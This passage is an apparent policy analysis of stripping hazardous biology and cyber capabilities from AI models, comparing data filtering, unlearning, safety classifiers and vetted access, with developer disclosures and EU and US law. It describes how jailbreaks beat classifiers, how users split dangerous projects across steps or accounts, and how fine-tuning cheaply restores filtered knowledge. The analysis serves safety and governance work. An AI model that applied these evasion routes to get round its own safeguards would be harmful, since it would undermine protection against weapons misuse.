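| Virology troubleshooting | Danger | 53.7% | 51.2% |

The largest gain was on a test of dangerous capabilities. Knowing how to fix a failed experiment helps both vaccine laboratories and attackers, so filtering out the training text that teaches this would presumably hurt both. But useful and dangerous skills did not overlap completely. OpenAI did not specifically train the model on virology, and its virology score did not rise. The comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI trained the new model to refuse fewer biology questions, which could explain some of the gains.

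The damage a filter does to a model's other abilities depends on how broad the filter is. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter harmed performance in neighbouring subjects far more than the weak one did. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues that even the weak filter's small harm was unavoidable, because a model that knows less biology will be worse at related subjects, and that a perfect filter would do more harm. In protein models, however, filtering out viruses hardly affected anything else.

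### Errors in a very large dataset

Small error rates add up in a dataset of trillions of tokens. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and one in every thousand, or 10 billion, is dangerous. A filter with 98% recall, like the term list in *Deep Ignorance*, would miss 200 million of them. That is two-thirds as much text as *Deep Ignorance* used to try to reteach its filtered models the removed material. If the list flagged 8.4% of the text, as it did in that paper's data, the developer would also lose 840 billion tokens, nearly all of them harmless.

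Text that filters miss would teach a model less than the same amount of concentrated fine-tuning, because it would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, but how much less is uncertain. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly extensive filtering. They also list filtering across languages and media other than text as unsolved problems.

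Some mistakes are easy to correct. If a filter removed too much, the developer can train the model further on the missing text. The model relearns this material easily, which also makes filtering weak against attackers.

If the filter removed too little, the developer may find out only when it tests the finished model. It can then try unlearning, which is easy to reverse, or start again. At the price of $5 per chip-hour used earlier, running 20,000 chips for 30 days costs

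20,000 × 24 × 30 × $5 = $72 million.

The delay could cost more than the computing if a rival released a model first. A developer can reduce this risk by testing its filter on small models, but the effects of filtering change with model size, so the results may not hold for a larger model.

### Extra work and post-training

Running the filter adds little to computing costs. Maintaining several versions of a model is a larger burden because the developer has to post-train, test and update each one. A Frontier Model Forum brief on biological misuse lists this extra development and maintenance as a drawback of building specialised models that lack dangerous knowledge.

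Anthropic avoids much of the work of removing capabilities by putting different classifiers around the same weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the same model is available to anyone as Fable 5.1 and only to vetted customers as Mythos 5.1. Using classifiers also lets the company change its mind about which uses to allow. When it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it began allowing the public to use its most capable model to look for software vulnerabilities. If it had removed that skill from the weights, it would have had to train the model again.

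Developers may also worry that filtering could interfere with post-training in ways they can't predict. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites research arguing that a model trained on toxic text represents toxicity more clearly internally, which makes toxic behaviour easier to train away. The paper's main finding is that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered text can work best. That finding is about filtering for quality, not for hazards, but it gives engineers a reason to be wary of discarding text.

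But removing knowledge does not always make a model harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, token filtering improved the results, while document filtering made them worse. The models were small and their refusal training was brief. None of the filtering experiments described earlier followed a model through the long post-training that leading models now receive, which might restore some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

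### Customers and benchmarks

AI companies are competing for the life science market. Newsio's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025) reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, told CNBC in October 2025 that the company wanted Claude to handle a sizeable share of the world's life science work, as it already did with coding. A year later, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described the company's partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and its own drug programmes.

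A developer's rivals want the same customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the companies with access to GPT-Rosalind, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* notes that Google's Gemini also has tools for life scientists. Security teams are eager customers too, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* describes many organisations as clamouring for access to Mythos. These reports show demand, but not how much revenue a company would lose by removing a capability.

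Companies also advertise some of the abilities they test for danger. According to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic launches enhanced Claude system supporting scientific research and translational data*, Anthropic promoted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Protocol QA, a test of laboratory procedures, when it released tools for life scientists in 2025. The model scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for humans. OpenAI uses a harder version of the same questions as one of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Removing this ability would make a model appear less dangerous on OpenAI's test, but it would also lower the model's score on the test that Anthropic advertised.

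Classifiers can also lower benchmark scores. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its public safeguards on, so an older model took over whenever the safeguards intervened on a cybersecurity or biology task. Those interventions probably caused the gap of about five points.

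### If a rival keeps the ability

A developer may argue that removing a capability achieves little because attackers can use someone else's model. Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic made a related point, noting that rival models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as its own.

The argument is easier to assess as a formula. Let A be a new model's ability at a harmful task, and B the ability of the best alternative that an attacker can already get. Releasing the model without safeguards adds

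max(A, B) − B.

If people could cause 80 units of harm with the model and 60 without it, releasing the model adds 20, and removing the capability could prevent all 20. If they could already cause 80 without the model, removal prevents no harm, and the developer has given up a useful ability.

A developer may keep a dangerous capability in an open-weight model because people can already get it elsewhere, so removing it would achieve little. This argument is sound when an equally capable model is already on thousands of private computers. It fails when the developer is about to publish the most capable open-weight model so far, because that release would irreversibly increase the capability available to everyone. If each developer keeps a dangerous capability because the others do, their decisions together keep it available, and any of them could have helped to change that.

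The argument is weaker for the most capable closed models, because attackers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That is a good reason to restrict access to the capability, but not necessarily to remove it, since classifiers may be able to block it. Any benefit from removing it also lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

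Closed models can speed up that process. Competitors sometimes use thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic warns that these competitors could then release models with the copied abilities but without adequate safeguards. Removal would help because competitors can't copy an ability that the original model lacks, but a classifier that blocks dangerous answers also keeps those answers from them.

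### Safety classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly any question. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

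Even a low false-positive rate means many false alarms for each dangerous request, because dangerous requests are so rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attempt to get help with a weapon, a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.38% of the others would block about 380 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to an older, less capable Opus model. Anthropic said its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes all users, most of whom never ask about biology. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (pharmaphorum) reports that researchers objected immediately. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the blocking as a running joke and says some users' sessions stopped in the middle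 of a task.

In August, after several weeks of work, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. This reduced the number of biology questions sent to the older model by about 85%. A patient could now ask Fable 5 about a lab result, but it still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use it for their work. A classifier can therefore be as restrictive for scientists as a broad filter, but the developer can start with a broad classifier and narrow it later, much as Wei had argued. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

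Classifiers can be very effective against ordinary requests. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.8 reproduced nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in a set of real programs when Anthropic turned its safeguards off, but only 1% with them on. Someone determined to get around the safeguards would probably do better. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. The Frontier Model Forum brief notes that users can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps or spread it across several accounts.

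Detecting such patterns requires the company to keep records of what people ask, which removing the capability does not. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days. Some business customers disliked this enough that Anthropic developed a system for keeping the records on the customers' own cloud storage.

### Vetted access

A company can also keep a capability in the model and restrict who can use it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. Applicants must show that they do legitimate research, have proper safety oversight and can control who uses the model. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions that its public models would refuse. The model should still refuse to help with weapons, but no automated monitor blocks its answers in real time. OpenAI calls the access rules the "primary safeguard", and it can investigate suspicious use and withdraw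 access.

Anthropic has similar programmes for life scientists and for security teams. It has also offered some rare-disease research projects exemptions from its biology classifiers. A company can grant such an exemption in a day, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge would need more training before it could help.

Vetting is slow, and many legitimate researchers have to wait. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered free or discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, but biologists and chemists could still use only Opus-class models for their research. Only organisations in the United States could get Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was open to applications from life scientists and security teams.

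Vetting can also let the wrong people in. Applicants may use stolen identities, and those with real credentials may still intend harm. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports that scientists were among the people Anthropic caught misusing its models.

### When the alternatives are enough

For a closed model, classifiers and vetted access can provide most of the protection that removal would, while keeping the capability available to people who need it. These safeguards work as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers and the classifiers resist jailbreaks. Rathi and Radford describe defending a model that still has a dangerous capability as a perpetual cat-and-mouse game, because each new jailbreak can expose it again. Removal can still serve as a second layer of protection, though how much it adds depends on whether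 the model can look up what it doesn't know.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither alternative protects against someone who runs the model privately. A developer that does not want to spread a dangerous ability therefore has to remove it before release or keep the weights to itself.

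## Which developers remove capabilities, and how is that known?

In the clearest disclosed case at a leading AI company, OpenAI filtered text on hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Most other large developers have described only routine filtering of abuse, personal data and low-quality text, and some have said nothing about filtering. Even for gpt-oss, outsiders cannot tell how much ability the filter removed, because OpenAI has not published results for an unfiltered version of the same model.

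### Routine filtering and weapons filtering

Almost every developer filters its pretraining data. Developers may remove duplicate pages and spam because these make the model worse, phone numbers because of privacy law, and pornography because they do not want the model to produce it. None of this filtering removes much of a model's knowledge of pathogens.

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes routine filtering of this kind. Meta removed websites with a lot of personal information, sites known for adult content and sites ranked as harmful under its own safety standards. In the model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from March 2025, Google said it filtered out child sexual abuse material, some personal data and content that breaks its policies. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes labelling more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety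 to help choose what to train on.

In its 2024 paper on DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek describes filtering out contentious material shaped by the values of particular regions. It reports that the model did slightly worse on moral questions tied to American values as a result. Developers rarely report such side effects, and this filter had nothing to do with weapons.

Words such as "harmful" and "unsafe" could cover some weapons material. A filter for harmful websites might well remove a page of bomb-making instructions, but it would probably keep the kind of scientific papers that the *Deep Ignorance* filter was built to remove.

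OpenAI has been more specific, but not consistently. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o lists information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the material it filtered out, alongside hateful and violent content. The equivalent passage in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions personal information and harmful or sensitive content, with sexual content involving minors as the example, but not weapons. OpenAI may have dropped the weapons filter, but it seems more likely that it just shortened the description, since it had released gpt-oss with a weapons filter two days earlier.

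These differences matter when someone describes filtering as widespread. Maiwald and colleagues call it "one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models", but a remark on O'Brien's page of short posts is that open-source developers have published little about data filtering. Neither statement comes with a count, and both could be right if developers filter without discussing it, or if Maiwald and colleagues include routine filtering in their description.

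### What developers have disclosed

The table covers filtering of pretraining data. "Nothing disclosed" means the developer described its filtering without mentioning weapons. "No statement known" means there is no well-known public description of its filtering. Neither phrase means that the developer does not filter. Most of these companies have since released newer models.

| Developer and model | Weapons-related material removed | Method | Effect of removing it | Routine filtering |
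|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Hazardous biology in particular | Weapons filter reused from GPT-4o | Not measured separately | Other harmful content |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Nothing disclosed | – | – | Personal data, sexual content involving minors, other harmful content |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Nothing disclosed | – | – | Duplicates, and unspecified "classification" |
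| Google, Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Nothing disclosed | – | – | Child sexual abuse material, personal data, content against Google's policies |
| Meta, Llama 3 (July 2024) | Nothing disclosed | – | – | Personal data, adult content, sites ranked as harmful |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | Nothing disclosed | – | – | Contentious regional content |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (May 2025) | Nothing disclosed | – | – | Labels for quality, subject and safety |
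| Nvidia, Mistral and Moonshot | No statement known | – | – | Not compared here |

The table omits Anthropic's decision not to train Opus 5 deliberately on cyber tasks, because that decision was about what to teach the model rather than what to delete from its data. It also omits unlearning, because none of these developers is known to have said that it used unlearning to remove weapons knowledge from a released model.

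### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to the model card, OpenAI trained them on trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, programming and general knowledge, and used the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. The card does not explain how those filters work, how much text they removed or how many dangerous documents they missed.

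OpenAI did publish a study of how dangerous someone could make the larger model by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

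In both subjects, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. In biology, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could already do with other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This test is better evidence for a release decision than the developer's statement that it filtered the data. It measures what a well-equipped attacker could get out of the finished model, and OpenAI is better at training models than almost any attacker would be. But it is poor evidence of the filter's effect. Without putting an unfiltered gpt-oss through the same fine-tuning, nobody can tell whether the model fell short of o3 because of the missing text or because it was weaker to begin with.

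The cybersecurity result points toward the second explanation. OpenAI described its filter as aimed mainly at biology and did not say that it removed hacking knowledge. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3 at hacking, so a model can evidently stay below o3 in a subject without a filter for it.

Letting the model browse the web makes the filter's effect even harder to see, because the model may be able to look up what the filter removed. OpenAI was still right to include browsing, since an attacker would also have web access, and including it makes the test a more realistic measure of the danger.

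The comparison with other open-weight models also applies only for a limited time, because better fine-tuning methods and better tools could make gpt-oss more dangerous than it was in OpenAI's tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. The gpt-oss study suggests a higher standard, in which the developer also attacks the filtered model by fine-tuning it and publishes what capabilities it recovers. Fine-tuning an unfiltered model in the same way would show how much of the remaining protection came from the filter.

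### Claude Opus 4

In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the training data as a mixture of public web pages, licensed and purchased data, data from users who had agreed to share it, and text Anthropic generated itself. It described its filtering in only one sentence, stating that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification".

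In February 2026, Anthropic described its data processing for Opus 4.6 in nearly the same sentence it had used for an earlier model nine months before. Both descriptions mention deduplication, which means removing repeated text, and classification, which could mean almost anything from sorting pages by quality to detecting documents about nerve agents. They don't establish whether either model had a weapons filter.

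Whatever filtering Anthropic applied did not keep Opus 4 clearly below the company's threshold for significant help with weapons. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections as a precaution, though it had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold.

One reason was an experiment on planning. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans:

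| Group | Average score | Score relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or less would be acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was slightly below the lower limit, but the groups were small. If both averages were off by their full margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Every plan contained critical failures.

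In two longer tests, the models had to carry out tasks that involved designing and acquiring a virus. Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as a sign of dangerous ability. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic considered Sonnet 4 safe enough to release without the stricter protections.

The card describes both models' training data in the same way, so its account of filtering cannot explain why one model was more worrying than the other. Differences in general ability are a more likely cause.

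Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well under the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic. The older Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. A weapons filter could explain why Opus 4 gained general skill without improving on these questions, but so could chance, since the scores differ by only one question and Anthropic said that human grading made them unreliable.

These results don't show that filtering failed. If Anthropic did filter weapons material, Opus 4 might have scored higher without the filter. Anthropic also gave the model search and research tools for the knowledge tests, which would have hidden some of a filter's effect. There is even less evidence for other weapons, because Anthropic did not run its own tests of chemical risk and does not publish the results of the nuclear and radiological tests it runs with a US government agency.

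Data filtering is also missing from Anthropic's published plan for protecting the model. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists classifiers that block answers in real time, slower classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards, vetting of users who get exemptions, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, outside firms that watch black markets, and procedures for fixing weaknesses quickly. The public version is redacted, so the omission does not prove that there was no filter, but it fits Jerry Wei's later explanation that Anthropic preferred to rely on classifiers.

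Anthropic gave a good deal of evidence for those classifiers. In a public contest against an early version, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be easier to beat. There is no comparable evidence about a weapons filter in any released Claude model. The company's August 2025 experiment measured the effect of filtering on models trained specifically for that test.

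### Surveys of the whole industry

Industry-wide accounts do little to fill the gaps. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the largest developers, published a report in June 2025 that covers both measures its members use and measures they are only researching. Its mention of data filtering therefore does not establish that any particular member filters out weapons-related data.

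The report classes unlearning as an exploratory method and states that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations", which they can implement and assess more reliably. A later brief from the Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' safety frameworks list general safeguards, such as refusal training and monitoring, but do not specify which of them suit biological risks. A company could follow such a framework fully without removing anything from its training data.

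The most relevant survey, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan and colleagues, 28 August 2026), examines how leading developers implement five kinds of safeguard against misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Two of them, pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques, change the model. Two others, monitoring and access control, apply when people use it. The fifth, testing before release, informs decisions about the others.

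Duan and colleagues thus list filtering as a current practice, whereas the Frontier Model Forum had listed unlearning and specialised models as ideas still under study. This supports the view that at least some leading developers filter for weapons material, but it does not mean that all of them do. Nor does the survey's list of five categories of safeguards mean that every model has all five.

Developers' own summaries can also leave it unclear whether they remove capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, summarizes the company's approach as model alignment, sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computer environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The list omits filtering, although OpenAI used it for gpt-oss a year earlier. OpenAI may still use filtering but consider it less important for models that stay on its own servers.

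General safety ratings don't show which developers remove capabilities either, because an overall grade combines many practices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but a company could filter weapons-related data carefully and still fail because of its other practices. A company could also earn a respectable grade while relying entirely on classifiers instead of filtering.

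### Biological models

A survey of 375 biological AI tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3%, or about 11 tools, had any safeguards. Since this figure includes every kind of safeguard, at most about 11 tools could have had a data filter that the surveyors recognised as one.

Many of the other tools may not need a filter. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those (about 14% of the highest-performing tools) were fully open-source. A missing safeguard matters most for that 14%.

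Filtering is better documented for the few biological models trained on filtered data than for chatbots. The developers of ESM3-open reported how many sequences they removed and compared the model with an unfiltered one. None of the chatbot developers in the table is known to have done this for a released model.

### Why outsiders cannot check

The effect of removing a capability is the difference between two scores:

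effect = score of the unfiltered model − score of the filtered model.

A developer that filters its training data normally publishes only the filtered model's test scores, which don't show how much difference the filter made. Suppose the model scores 60% on a test of dangerous biology. If an unfiltered version would have scored 75%, filtering lowered the score by 15 percentage points. If it would also have scored 60%, filtering had no effect on the score.

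Training a second copy of a leading model without the filter would show whether the filter worked, but could cost tens of millions of dollars. A developer could instead train small models with and without the filter and publish the results, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The filter's effect might differ in larger models, but the results would at least show whether it works in small ones.

Closed models are particularly hard for outsiders to examine. When a model gives no useful answer, an outsider often can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or another safeguard blocked the answer. The developer can remove those other safeguards for its own tests, but outsiders generally need its permission to test without them.

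Anyone can test an open-weight model for a dangerous ability, and whether the ability is present matters most for safety. It is harder to tell why a model lacks the ability, since a low score could result from filtering, from unlearning, or from the model being too small to have learned much biology. Even a fine-tuning test is hard to interpret, because without an unfiltered version of the model for comparison, researchers have no firm standard for what counts as slow relearning.

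Publishing training data would help outsiders check what a model could have learned. Nvidia has released much of the pretraining data for its Nemotron models, so outsiders could search it for papers on dangerous viruses. Finding very few would be good evidence that the model had little chance to learn the subject from that data, whether Nvidia had removed the papers or never collected them. Most leading developers keep their pretraining data secret.

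Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic says it redacted its safeguards report to protect company information, withhold details that could help attackers, and leave out unfinished analyses. A complete list of the terms and documents a filter removes could show someone what to train a model on to restore the knowledge. An attacker seems less likely to benefit from knowing what share of the data a company removed, how often its filter missed test documents, or how far scores fell in a small experiment.

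The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. Commercial caution is probably one reason, since details of training data can help a rival. Publishing a weak result would also embarrass a company that had cited its filter as a reason to release a model.

A trusted outside assessor could check the sensitive details without publishing them. They could run the filter on hidden test documents, inspect a sample of what it removed and compare small models trained with and without it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper listed by GovAI, argues for closer assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Training data is one example, because outsiders can't judge it from the finished product. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the UK Business, Innovation,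 Science and Trade Committee named independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps to fill.

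## Do laws and governments give developers a reason to remove capabilities?

Laws and governments give developers only a weak reason to remove capabilities. None of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States requires a developer to remove a capability. The EU's code of practice lists data filtering as one option among several, and the California and New York laws leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. The US government applied more direct pressure in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for 19 days. But Anthropic had already started leaving cyber tasks out of some models' training.

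| Rule | Which models | What it requires on removal | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Presumed to include any above 10²⁵ training operations | Nothing specific; the code lists data filtering as an example | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | A published plan for "applying mitigations", with none named | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
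| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The most advanced models | Nothing | None | Voluntary |

### The European code

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The European Commission expects these rules to affect only a few companies. According to Georgetown University's CSET, Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not specify which safeguards to use.

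The details are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter for the Commission. A company can show that it complies with the Act in some other way, but signing the code reduces its paperwork.

Companies that sign must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The first of the code's eight example safeguards is "filtering and cleaning training data", but that passage mentions only text that might teach a model bad habits, such as misrepresenting its own reasoning, and not weapons knowledge. Unlearning is not among the examples. The code comes closest to recommending removal in its introductory principles, which encourage methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

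The developer of a closed model can therefore choose refusal training, classifiers or vetted access instead, since all three are on the same list. An open-weight developer has fewer choices because its safeguards have to suit how it releases the model. Classifiers and refusals offer little protection once the weights are public, so data filtering is one of the few listed safeguards that would still have some effect.

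Even filtering might not satisfy a strict reading of the code, since undoing it cost less than $200 in computing in the experiments described earlier. The code does not define how much resistance is "sufficient", and a developer can also meet it by holding back the weights at first, without removing any capabilities.

The way the code measures risk creates a stronger incentive to remove capabilities. The code requires each company to sort models into risk tiers based on what the models can do, and to state which safeguards each tier needs. Removing a capability could keep a model in a lower tier, but adding a classifier would not, because the code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

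Before releasing a model, the company must also send the EU's AI Office a report that compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited". A model is fully elicited when testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. Removing a capability can lower both risks, while adding a classifier lowers only the risk with safeguards in place. For an open-weight model, testers would arguably have to fine-tune it too, which could restore much of what the developer had removed.

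A developer can also qualify for lighter duties. Normally it must give outside evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It is exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model with respect to the same risk. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report for such a model. A developer that removed dangerous biology capabilities might qualify more easily for that risk, though a model that was just weak at biology could qualify too.

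The reports to the AI Office must describe the training data, every safeguard and its limitations. Regulators should therefore learn whether a developer filtered out weapons material, which outsiders usually can't determine. They won't necessarily learn how much difference the filter made, since the code does not require the developer to train an unfiltered model for comparison.

It is too early to judge the effect of these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order recalls until August 2026. The possible fines are large enough to matter. A company with annual revenue of €10 billion could be fined 3% of that, or €300 million.

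### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law available in the AI policy database AGORA, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they approach "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", but it can omit filtering and unlearning.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Filters mostly remove published papers and web pages, so much of what they remove might fall under this exclusion. But a model that combined public facts into expert guidance on making a weapon could still count as a catastrophic risk.

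The law also gives developers less reason to remove hacking skills than weapons knowledge. It counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks that a human hacker directs with the model's help.

A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which could discourage specific promises. If a company writes that it will filter dangerous virology out of its pretraining data and then doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue. Promising only "appropriate safeguards" is less risky. A developer can change its framework later, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

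Another provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. This should at least make claims about filtering more accurate, because a developer that exaggerated the effect of its filter could be liable unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on mitigations, but requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". The governor signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

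The amendments removed what would have been the most direct incentive. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer with a dangerous model would have had to make it safer or withhold it. That version also covered some models made by distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law leaves them out, although distillation can give a smaller model some of the abilities of a larger one.

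New York's requirements could still become stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which will start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' focus on transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The history of unlearning supports that argument. A law passed in early 2024 might have required RMU, an unlearning method whose effects researchers had largely reversed before the end of the year.

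Federal policy could weaken these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Compute thresholds

All these laws use the amount of computing that went into training to help decide which models they cover. A common estimate for a language model is

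C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the two states' definitions match. Both count the original training run, later fine-tuning and other changes toward the threshold, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting training into stages. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

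In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year fell below the state threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

If Anthropic counts operations as the laws do, those models are not "frontier models" in either state. Anthropic would not have to publish the risk assessments the laws require for frontier models, or apply its legally binding framework to those models, though it could choose to do both. It would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold, and "most" suggests that it had. In Europe, the stricter rules would still apply to any of these models above 10²⁵ operations.

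The chairs who drafted the EU code have the opposite complaint, that their threshold could cover too many models. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggest that the Commission consider thresholds based on capabilities, among other things.

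A compute threshold gives developers no reason to remove dangerous capabilities. A developer that replaces dangerous documents with harmless ones still trains the same number of parameters on the same number of tokens, so training compute stays the same. Under a capability threshold, however, removing the dangerous ability could take the model out of the strictest category.

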